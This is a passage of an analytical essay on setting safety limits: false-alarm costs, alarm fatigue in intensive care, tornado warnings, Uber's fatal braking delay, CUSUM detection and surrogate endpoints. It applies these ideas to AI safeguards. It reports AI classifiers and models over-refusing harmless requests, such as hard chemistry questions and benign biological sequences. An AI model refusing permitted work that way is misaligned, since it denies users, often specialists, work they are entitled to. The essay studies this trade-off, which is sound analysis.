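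In the plant example, this would mean extra effort on fires while leaks stayed the same or got worse. But Karnofsky also says the requirement led the company to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. Total effort therefore grew, and ordinary security may have ended up better than it would have been with no requirement. We can't tell from his account whether it did, because he doesn't measure the neglected work and he was explaining why he wanted to replace the policy. His account does show that displacement can happen among people who take the harm seriously.

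### Limits whose benefits spread

The four-hour limit on emergency waits in England is the clearest case of a limit improving more than it measures, because effort to cut waits seems to have reduced deaths as well. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, this is a negative C₁₂, meaning that more effort on one task makes additional effort on the other easier.

Readmissions for conditions outside the programme fell too, by 0.76 points on the fuller count. A general trend is the simpler explanation, because hospitals that faced no penalty improved even more, though the programme may also have had a similar effect here if better discharge planning helps every patient.

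Karnofsky similarly reports that many departments had to cooperate to put Anthropic's weapons filters into service, keep them running and deal with customer complaints. He expects that experience to help with defences against other kinds of misuse. This is plausible, but so far only an expectation.

A limit seems more likely to reduce other harms too when the easiest way to meet it is to improve something that affects several hazards, such as staffing, maintenance or training. A designer can check this beforehand by asking the people who must comply what they would do first. Hiring another doctor, for example, will probably have wider benefits than reassigning one from the next ward.

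### Accounting for total harm

To find out whether a limit reduced harm overall, an evaluator has to add the change in the harm it measures to the change in the harms it doesn't:

change in total harm = change in measured harm + change in unmeasured harm

Both changes are relative to what would have happened without the limit, and both are easy to get wrong. In the plant, they are −6.7 and +33.3, so total harm rises by 26.7.

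The choice of comparison can make displaced harm look like a benefit. Evaluators often compare what a limit covers with something similar that it doesn't cover, as Sabbatini and colleagues did with other medical conditions. If an evaluator compared fires with leaks, she would see fires improve by 6.7 while leaks got worse by 33.3, and would credit the limit with an improvement of 40. The comparison has to come from somewhere the limit can't draw effort from, such as a similar plant in a region without the limit. When a limit's benefits spread to the comparison group, the comparison understates them and a good limit looks useless.

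Evaluators should also track outcomes for the same group of people, however those people are classified. If hospitals stop admitting the mildest cases of heart failure, the death rate among admitted patients will rise although nobody is worse off. Counting deaths among everyone in a region with heart failure, admitted or not, avoids this problem. Tracking people this way also avoids the problem with observation stays, because a patient who returns to a hospital bed counts the same whether the hospital bills the stay as an admission or as observation.

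Evaluators can't include every unmeasured harm, but they can choose which to include by asking where the effort to meet the limit came from and where the excluded cases could have gone. For a limit on hospital readmissions, that means checking observation stays, emergency visits, deaths and the care of other inpatients. The evaluation also has to cover enough time for delayed harm to appear. For example, a doctor judging an insulin suspension should check the next morning's glucose reading.

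Some harms, such as deaths and readmissions, have no common unit. An evaluator can weight them and add them up, but the total will depend on the weights. It is often better to report them separately and calculate how many avoided readmissions would have to be worth one death for the programme to break even. Readers can then judge for themselves.

The evidence that the readmission penalties had a net benefit would be convincing if all returns to hospital fell relative to similar hospitals that faced no penalty, and deaths among everyone with the three conditions did not meaningfully rise. The confidence interval for deaths would have to exclude any rise large enough to cancel the benefit, so finding no statistically significant rise would not be enough. The interval for heart failure does not exclude such a rise.

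For a training-compute threshold, an evaluator could run the same tests of dangerous abilities every year on models above and below the line, with ample inference compute and as much fine-tuning as an outsider could afford. If the models below the line stayed well behind, the threshold would still be identifying the more dangerous models. For a security requirement, a company could hire attackers and let them choose how to break in. If they got in less often than before the requirement, counting all routes, the effort spent meeting it would have reduced the total risk of theft.

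## What false alarms cost, and where to set the limit

Even a limit that nobody games and that moves no harm elsewhere will sometimes trigger when there is no danger. If the harm is rare enough, most alarms will be false even with an accurate detector.

### Rare harms and good detectors

Suppose an AI service handles a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. The *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is one in 10,000. A detector that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones will catch 95 harmful actions a day and miss 5. It will also flag about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Its *predictive value*, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 95 out of about 5,095, or 1.9%.

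Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the predictive value only to 2%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 3.7%, and for half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 10,500. The base rate matters just as much. If 1,000 of the million actions were harmful, 16% of the same detector's alarms would be right. In a laboratory test where half the examples were harmful, the figure would be over 99%, so a good test result may be a poor predictor of how the detector will do in service.

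### A cost for each kind of error

A predictive value of 1.9% sounds hopeless, but the limit may still be worth having. Let p be the probability that a particular action is harmful. Blocking it does damage only if it was harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of allowing it is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when

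p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, so the limit should act whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. The average probability of harm among alarms in the example is well above that. If each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the limit does 5,000 units of harm a day to harmless users and prevents 95,000. The two amounts would be equal if a miss were about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

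The average accuracy of the alarms can mislead, though, because the rule applies to each action separately. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, so that the detector catches 97 harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Almost 1% of all alarms are still right, nearly ten times the 0.1% cut-off. But the change has caught two more harmful actions and added 5,000 false alarms, so only 0.04% of the added alarms are right. They cause 5,000 units of loss and prevent 2,000, so the operator should not have lowered the threshold.

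The rule assumes that the operator can turn the detector's scores into accurate probabilities and that a block prevents the whole harm. It also assumes that alarms remain equally effective however many there are, which is often false when a person has to respond. Suppose the detector only alerts reviewers, who follow up 90% of alarms when they get 1,000 a day but only 40% when they get 5,095. With the 95% detector, they would stop 38 harmful actions a day. With a less sensitive detector that caught 80 harmful actions and raised 1,000 alarms a day, they would stop 72.

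### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals call this problem *alarm fatigue*. Staff who hear too many alarms become slower to respond or stop responding. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

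Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms, using all the recorded heart tracings as well as blood pressure and oxygen signals. They judged 88.8% false. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms, which makes the overall figure less typical, but even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

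A correct alarm can also be useless. The monitors correctly reported 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, not counting those in one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the 168 lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients.

The hospital could have avoided many of these alarms without missing more emergencies. Some monitors gave alarms for a deadly rhythm when patients made movements such as brushing their teeth, although one of the seven heart tracings clearly showed a normal beat. Another patient's heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the alarm limit was set at 130. The patient also had a constant irregular rhythm that set off repeated alerts. Nobody adjusted the limit or turned off the alerts, and together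 they produced more than 30,000 alarms in six days.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. They describe a death, reported in the press in 2010, in which a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and government investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, nurses sometimes ignore alarms or wrongly turn them off. Responding to false alarms also takes time. Intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working hours on alarms, according to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*. These reports are good evidence that alarm fatigue exists, but they don't show how many more emergencies a hospital's staff would catch if it halved the alarms.

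### Do people stop sheltering from tornadoes?

Tornado warnings allow a better test because some places get more false alarms than others. About three-quarters of US warnings are false, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warning period.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people by telephone soon after 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, asking what they had done. People in counties with a higher share of false warnings were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimate that residents of a county with ten more false alarms per hundred warnings had about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. They urge caution, partly because only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part.

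Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such link in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. The actual share of false warnings in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported acting on a warning. The sample was larger, but the counties differed less, so an effect would be hard to detect. On average, 87% of their warnings were false, and about 30% of respondents lived where every warning in the past five years had been false.

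Both studies found that people greatly underestimate how many warnings are false. Respondents in the south-eastern states put the share at 39% on average, and their guesses had no relation to the true figure for their county. This counts against the simple explanation that people keep count of false alarms and lose trust. Lim and colleagues even found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and take more care.

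The surveys also record only whether people respond, so they may miss delays. In Carnation, Washington, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told the magazine Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

Death counts don't depend on what people remember or admit. Lim and colleagues describe a 2009 study by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. Those areas may differ in other ways, but taken with the telephone survey, the finding suggests that false alarms probably make people somewhat less likely to respond to warnings. The size of the effect is uncertain, and none of these studies suggests that most people stop responding.

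The size of the effect matters because forecasters have put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms since 2012. The share of false warnings has fallen, but so have the share of tornadoes they warn of and the time people get to prepare, according to research that Lim and colleagues cite. James Spann, a television forecaster in Alabama, would probably accept this tradeoff. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, he says he has no doubt that false alarms killed people in 2011, when nearly 80% of warnings in Birmingham were false. If he is right, warning less often may have saved lives, but if the surveys that found no effect are right, the country has accepted more missed tornadoes mainly to save people time.

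In 2007 the National Weather Service stopped issuing tornado warnings for whole counties and began warning only the area in a storm's path. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that this would shrink the warned area by 70% to 75% and save over 160 million person-hours under warning each year, worth $1.9 billion. Because many people ignore warnings, the estimated saving in time actually spent sheltering is only about 66 million person-hours, worth $750 million. This adjustment is reasonable, but it also means that the more people ignore warnings, the lower the estimated cost of false alarms.

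### Uber's one-second pause

Designers who worry about false alarms can also build a delay into the limit. On March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

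The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first one way and then another, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber said it had added this pause because it was concerned that the system would detect hazards that weren't there and make extreme manoeuvres. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. She was looking down until about a second before impact.

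After the pause, the design allowed hard braking only if it would avoid the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not do that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. It struck the woman at 39 miles per hour.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the software detected the emergency. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour. But Uber had capped how quickly the braking could build up, and under that cap the impact speed would still have been about 35 miles per hour. Removing the pause would have helped much more if Uber had removed the cap too.

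Uber's concern about needless braking was reasonable. In the previous year and a half, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Uber's mistake was to treat the operator as a reliable backup. A miss by the software does little harm if an attentive operator is ready to brake, but it can kill someone if the operator is looking at a phone, so the right threshold depended on how closely operators watched the road. NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber had made testing more dangerous by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

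The car had Volvo's own collision system, which switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds, even if the driver did nothing. It avoided the collision in 17 versions and reduced the speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but the difference from the actual crash is large.

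### Who decides how bad a miss is

The cost rule depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and measurement can't fully settle that. Two people may agree on every error rate and still disagree about where to set the limit. Someone who thinks a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm would block an action at a 1% probability of harm, while someone who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad would block at 0.01%. The two errors also often harm different people, since a wrongly blocked user gets little of the protection that the limit gives possible victims.

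The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid judgements of this kind. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

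Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who have to act. For a safety limit, the developer would publish how likely each detector score is to indicate harm, and a regulator or customer would choose the threshold. A school and a chemical company could then use the same detector with different thresholds.

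Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas strengthened the point by showing that values can influence research earlier, when researchers classify their evidence. Her main example was research on whether dioxins cause cancer, in which pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. Researchers had to decide how to classify the borderline slides before they could calculate a probability, and that decision could lead to needless regulation if they called too many cancerous, or to more disease if they called too few.

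Evaluators of AI models face a similar choice. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether models could tell toxins from harmless biological sequences, but the models sometimes refused to assess a sequence. Counting these refusals as correct warnings, instead of excluding them, can change the measured share of toxins caught about tenfold. Neither method is plainly wrong, because a refusal stops the user but doesn't show that the model recognised the danger.

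Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful because it puts the largest value judgement where other people can see it and object. But it can't remove that judgement from an automated limit, because the limit acts without anyone considering the particular case, so somebody must choose the threshold beforehand.

### How often AI classifiers block harmless requests

AI developers have published some of the error rates needed to choose a limit. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that its classifiers for dangerous requests wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder test written by specialists. The classifiers raised the share of requests refused in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

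The average is low, but the errors are spread unevenly among users. A user who sends 20 requests a day, with 0.38% of them blocked, will be blocked about once every two weeks. A chemist whose 20 questions were all as hard as GPQA's would be blocked about five times a day. Few people do such demanding work all day, but the specialists who could get the most from the model are likely to face the most false alarms.

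Developers can also help blocked specialists without moving the threshold, by using a larger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless chemistry questions and were just as hard to get around. A larger classifier needs more computing on every request, so part of the burden shifts from the specialist to the developer.

A model can also refuse by itself, without a separate classifier. *BioFirewall* reports how often three of Anthropic's models did so:

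| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Haiku refused no sequences, harmless or toxic, so its lack of false alarms means little. Opus refused about a sixth as many harmless sequences as Sonnet, and the difference between their results on toxins was small enough that it may be due to chance. Opus was therefore better at telling toxins from harmless sequences, not just more permissive. Even so, if one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, only about 1% of Opus's refusals would be correct.

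Error rates don't measure how much harm a wrong block does. The user usually gets a refusal or an answer that stops partway, and can then rephrase the request, try another model or give up. A student may lose a few minutes. A toxicologist who is blocked every day may move to a service with weaker filters, and then the developer has lost a customer without making anyone safer. If a developer also counts blocks towards suspending an account, a false alarm does far more harm than the loss of one answer, and the threshold should be correspondingly higher.

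Wrong blocks are hard to undo because a user with bad intentions can give the same explanation as an honest user. A developer can check who its users are and exempt trusted laboratories, which spares many specialists. But students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them, and somebody might steal or misuse any exempt account.

### Graded responses

A limit doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything. Suppose, as before, that blocking a harmless action costs 1 unit and a miss costs 1,000. The developer adds a slower second check, which costs a harmless user only 0.05 units in waiting and stops 80% of harmful actions. Compared with doing nothing, the check saves 800 units on a harmful action and costs 0.05 on a harmless one, so it is worthwhile when

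p > 0.05 / (0.05 + 800), or about 0.006%

Compared with the check, a full block saves another 200 units on a harmful action and costs another 0.95 on a harmless one. It is worthwhile when

p > 0.95 / (0.95 + 200), or about 0.47%

With a hard stop alone, the cut-off was 0.1%. With the milder response added, actions between 0.1% and 0.47% get a check instead of a block, and actions between 0.006% and 0.1%, which used to pass freely, now get one too. This reduces both false alarms and misses, as long as the check imposes little burden and stops most of the harm.

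As with the engine tests, a second check helps most when it fails in different ways from the first. If it had the same error rates as the original detector but unrelated errors, the 5,095 daily alarms would lead to only about 115 blocks, of which 90 would be correct, but about five more harmful actions would get through. In practice, a difficult but innocent chemistry question may well fool both checks, so the improvement will be smaller.

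Volvo's system warned the driver before it braked. Uber's system gave no warning during its one-second delay, although it could have sounded an alert as soon as it detected an emergency. A false alert would have been much less risky than braking hard for a hazard that wasn't there.

Grading alarms by urgency works badly if the lower levels fill up with needless alerts. The San Francisco monitors already had four levels, from a silent message to three beeps that repeated until somebody responded, and still sounded 187 times per bed per day. Ignoring the lowest level could also be dangerous. A silent message appeared when a heart tracing was too noisy, and if the noise continued, the monitor stopped checking for dangerous rhythms. It sounded an alarm when this happened, but the nurse had to notice it among many others.

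A hard stop is better when the harm is quick and irreversible, or when no milder action would prevent much of it. Milder responses also give people trying to get around a limit more chances to learn where it is. A limit that only triggers a review depends on someone having time to do the review.

### Data that would help place the line

Most operators could start by taking a random sample of actions that only just triggered the limit and having reviewers judge how many were harmful. The limit should trigger more readily if the harmful share is above the cut-off given by the cost rule, and less readily if it is below. Operators can't learn this from the average across all alarms, because it includes the obvious cases.

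Reviewers also need a random sample of actions that the limit allowed, since misses raise no alarm. When harm is rare, this sample has to be very large. Reviewers should report results separately for groups such as chemists and students. Different reviewers should judge the borderline cases independently, so that readers can see how much the error rates depend on how those cases are classified.

To measure the harm false alarms do, a developer could follow a sample of wrongly blocked users and record how many rephrased the request, left the service or abandoned the work. Measuring alarm fatigue requires an experiment. A hospital could randomly assign some wards to alarm settings tailored to each patient, leave the other wards as they are, and compare how quickly staff respond to real emergencies and how many emergencies the monitors fail to detect. Forecasters can't easily randomise tornado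 warnings, but researchers could compare how people in the same counties responded before and after the share of false warnings fell.

None of this would settle how bad a miss is, but the sample near the threshold would show how bad the operator has assumed it to be. If one in 400 of the actions just over the threshold is harmful, the operator is treating a miss as about 400 times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose that figure. Users, regulators and possible victims could then argue about whether 400 is right.

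## Can a limit act in time when harm is measured late?

A limit can avoid some false alarms by waiting for more evidence, as Uber's software did when it paused for a second before braking. The harm added by waiting depends on how late the limit already is and how fast the harm grows during the wait.

### Four delays

When harm appears long after its cause, a limit can still act in time if it measures the cause. Diseases from asbestos typically take decades to develop, so a limit that waited for workers to fall ill would respond to conditions that ended long ago. A limit on fibres in the air can act the same day, and the slow onset leaves time to get people out before they have breathed in enough to do serious harm. Similarly, low glucose may lead to seizures once it has lasted two to four hours, according to Elleri and colleagues, so a pump that reacts to glucose instead of waiting for a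 seizure has those hours in which to work.

A reading can also lag behind what it measures, as glucose under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood. Analysis adds more delay. Smoothing the data accounts for part of the glucose sensor's 16-minute lag, and collecting and checking the data in a clinical trial can take years.

The response takes time as well. If a pump only sounds an alarm, its wearer has to respond, and *Type 1 Diabetes Hypoglycemia Prediction Algorithms* (Tsichlaki, Koumakis and Tsiknakis, 2022) describes a study in which 71% of patients did not react to alarms during the night. A pump that stops automatically avoids this delay, but the insulin it has already delivered keeps working. Rapid-acting insulin has its strongest effect one to two hours after the dose, according to *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* (Pinnaro and Tansey, 2021).

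These delays add up when each step has to wait for the one before. For the pump, 16 minutes for the sensor and one to two hours for the insulin total roughly 75 to 135 minutes. Most of that range is below the two hours after which seizures become a danger, so a stop triggered by low glucose has a fair chance of preventing a seizure, though it comes too late to prevent the low itself.

Steps add less delay when they run in parallel. If a developer builds stronger safeguards while a test is still under way, the two jobs together take only as long as the longer one. People outside the company may wait even longer if it is slow to disclose what went wrong.

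### What grows during the delay

For the glucose sensor, the error was the rate of change multiplied by the delay. That works for something that changes at a steady rate. If a quantity keeps doubling, the delay does more damage:

growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and measuring it takes a year. The ability doubles three times before the result arrives, so it is then 2³ = 8 times what the test measured. If a limit acts when the result reaches the tolerable level, the ability is already at eight times that level. To act in time, the limit has to trigger when the result reaches one eighth of the tolerable level.

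| Total delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 months | 22.6 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 24 months | 64 | 16 | 4 |

The total delay must include the time until the response takes effect. If the developer needs another four months to install safeguards, the eightfold growth becomes sixteenfold. The interval between tests can add to the delay too. If a test starts only once a year and takes a year, the ability might cross the trigger just after one test has begun. The first result to show this would arrive almost two years later, after growth of nearly 64 times.

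Faster measurement helps a great deal for the same reason. Cutting the measurement delay from a year to six months reduces the growth during that delay from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2.8, so the limit could trigger at about a third of the tolerable level.

The calculation's accuracy depends on the estimate of the doubling time. If the ability doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, and a limit set at one eighth of the tolerable level acts at twice that level. If growth slows to one doubling a year, the same limit acts at only a quarter of the tolerable level, and the developer would have introduced safeguards well before anyone needed them.

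### How long to wait for better evidence

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page described *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), a test for quickly detecting a change in a stream of measurements. Suppose an inspector measures the pollution in a factory's waste water every day. She records each reading as a distance from the normal average, in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings ordinarily vary). She wants to know as soon as the average has risen by one standard deviation, but she can't conclude much from one high reading, because ordinary days produce them too.

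She therefore keeps a running sum. Each day she adds the new reading minus one half, and if the sum falls below zero she sets it back to zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + reading − ½)

One half is midway between the normal average of 0 and the suspected new average of 1, so readings above it count as evidence of a rise and readings below it as evidence against one. The sum tends to fall by half a unit a day and keeps returning to zero until the average rises, after which it tends to climb by half a unit a day. The inspector raises the alarm when the sum reaches a fixed value, called the alarm line.

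For example, readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.6 and 0.7 give sums of 0, 0, 0.6, 1.0, 2.1 and 2.3. With the line at 2, she would raise the alarm on the fifth day, although no single reading is very unusual. Without the reset to zero, a long run of low readings could cancel out new evidence of a rise.

A higher line gives fewer false alarms but a longer wait. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how good this exchange can be. When false alarms are rare, the shortest delay that any test can guarantee in the worst case is approximately

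delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) ÷ information gained per observation

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both times are numbers of observations. The information is the average strength of the evidence that one observation provides after the change. For a rise of one standard deviation it is ½, which is also the amount the sum grows each day. Page's test achieves this delay.

If the inspector accepts one false alarm per 1,000 observations, the delay is 6.9 ÷ 0.5, or about 14 observations. If she accepts only one per million, it is 13.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 28. For a rise of this size, the formula overestimates both delays by three or four observations, but the difference between them is about right, so cutting false alarms a thousandfold adds about 14 observations to the delay.

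Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how often observations arrive. With a sensor reading every five minutes, one false alarm per 1,000 readings means one every three and a half days, with a delay of about 70 minutes. One per million means one every nine and a half years, but the delay rises to 2 hours 20 minutes, and low glucose may cause a seizure sooner than that. The real delays would be longer, because successive glucose readings are similar and each adds less information than the formula assumes. With one laboratory trial a year, the 14 observations that a sensor collects in 70 minutes would take 14 years.

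Small changes take much longer to detect because the information in each observation is proportional to the square of the size of the change. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 observations, a rise of half a standard deviation takes about 55 observations to detect.

Tsichlaki and colleagues review a study that applied this idea to 54 people with diabetes, using forecasts of glucose 30 minutes ahead. Comparing each forecast with a threshold detected 89% of lows and raised no alarm in 67% of cases without a low. A CUSUM test on the forecasts detected 87.5% of lows and raised no alarm in 74% of cases without one. The CUSUM test therefore avoided some false alarms while missing few additional lows, although a weighted average of recent forecasts did slightly better still.

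Requiring forecasts to agree can make a system miss more lows. In another study in the review, the system acted when enough of its five forecasting methods predicted a low. It caught 84% of night-time lows when two methods had to agree, but only 60% when three did.

### Early signs in place of the outcome

When an outcome takes too long to observe, researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement that stands in for it. For example, a cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see who lives longer could take years.

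A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still mislead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do if researchers are to rely on it for judging a treatment. It has to be related to the outcome, and it also has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing whether she was treated should not improve our prediction of her outcome. If a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart, treated patients will do worse than untreated patients whose tumours are the same size. Tumour size then fails the test, even if it accurately predicts survival among untreated patients.

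The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard warning about relying on a proxy. After a heart attack, people whose hearts produce many irregular extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats, expecting to prevent deaths. CAST tested whether the drugs did prevent them. It first gave each patient a drug and admitted to the main trial only those whose extra beats the drug suppressed. It then randomly assigned these patients to keep taking the drug or to take a placebo.

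In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the New England Journal of Medicine. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats well enough to pass the surrogate test in every one of these patients, yet they more than doubled the death rate. If suppressing the extra beats did any good, the drugs must have done even more harm in some other way. The usual explanation is that they can set off fatal rhythms in a damaged heart.

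This is causal Goodhart in a medical setting. Extra heartbeats were a good indicator of danger as long as nobody interfered with them, but suppressing them with a drug didn't remove the danger. Nobody was gaming the measure, and better heart recordings wouldn't have helped.

Researchers can check Prentice's criterion only with data on the outcome they wanted to avoid waiting for. They usually have such data for older treatments and have to assume that a new one works in a similar way. CAST shows how much can depend on that assumption. A surrogate is safer when researchers act on it while a trial of the real outcome continues and can overturn their decision.

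### Stopping insulin early

Insulin pumps allow a good comparison between acting on a reading and acting on a forecast, because researchers have run randomised trials of both. Jacobsen, Sherr and colleagues (2023), in *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, found 11 studies of automatic suspension (1,130 participants), 10 of them randomised.

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested pumps that suspend insulin only once the glucose reading is low. Three of the investigators worked for Medtronic, the pump's maker. For three months, 121 people used pumps with this feature and 126 used pumps without it. Those with the feature averaged 1.5 night-time lows per week, compared with 2.2 for those without it. The remaining lows were also milder, with a combined measure of depth and duration falling by 37.5%,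 according to Medical Xpress (2013). Average glucose over the three months, measured by a blood test, changed about equally in both groups.

All four severe lows occurred in people without suspension. This is encouraging, but if suspension had no effect, all four would still fall in that group about one time in fifteen.

The trial gives only indirect evidence on false stops. After 1,438 night-time suspensions that ran the full two hours, glucose averaged 92.6 mg/dl, well within the safe range. We might expect a higher average if most of the stops had been false. But the average comes from sensor readings, and a sensor that reads too low would cause a false stop and then make it look justified, as probably happened in the small group described earlier.

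*A Randomized Trial of a Home System to Reduce Nocturnal Hypoglycemia* (Maahs, Calhoun and colleagues, 2014) tested a system that stops insulin when it forecasts glucose below 80 mg/dl within 30 minutes, and restarts insulin as soon as glucose rises. Forty-five people aged 15 to 45 used it at home for about 42 nights each. Each night, a bedside computer randomly switched the forecasting on or off without telling them.

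| | Forecasting off | Forecasting on |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a reading of 60 mg/dl or less | 33% | 21% |
| Typical time below 60 in eight hours | 23 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Nights with a reading above 180 | 57% | 59% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 180 | 21% | 27% |
| Mornings with blood glucose above 250 | 6% | 6% |

So over 100 nights, forecasting prevented lows on about 12 nights and added about 6 mornings with high glucose. Neither very high morning glucose nor raised ketones became more common. The increase in high mornings was larger among younger people. In a later trial that Vettoretti and Facchinetti review, children aged 11 to 14 woke with glucose above 180 after 42% of nights with forecasting and 32% of nights without it.

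Forecasting also stopped the pump often, on 76% of nights, but only 45% of nights without forecasting had a reading of 70 or less. Because nights were assigned at random, the pump must have stopped on at least 31% of the nights with forecasting even though glucose would never have fallen to 70. That is about four in ten of the nights with a stop. The wearer did not need these stops to avoid a low, though not all of them were mistakes by the system's own standard, which was a forecast below 80.

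The needless stops did little damage because they were short. On a typical night, insulin was off for 71 minutes in total. *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* reports similar results for ten people in another trial. Their 52 stops lasted 41 minutes on average, and glucose rose by about 23 mg/dl where the researchers could measure the rise. When Sherr and colleagues stopped pumps at random for two hours, glucose the next morning was 50 mg/dl higher.

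The forecasts couldn't fully offset insulin that was already active. Maahs and colleagues found low blood sugar in the first three hours of the night on 14% of nights with forecasting and 18% without. Among nights with no low in those hours, the figures for the rest of the night were 8% and 18%. The system therefore prevented about a fifth of the early lows but more than half of the later ones, a difference the investigators attribute to insulin from before bedtime.

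Pinnaro and Tansey conclude that forecasting pumps leave people with less time below 70 than pumps that wait for a low reading. The size of the advantage is hard to judge from these two trials, which studied different people and measured lows differently. It may also be modest over a whole day. *Predictive insulin-suspend algorithm cuts hypoglycemia without consequent hyperglycemia* (medwireNews, 2018) describes a trial of a commercial forecasting pump in which 102 people spent 3.1% of their time below 70 with forecasting and 4.5% without, a difference of about 20 minutes a day.

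### A biology trial and the models that overtook it

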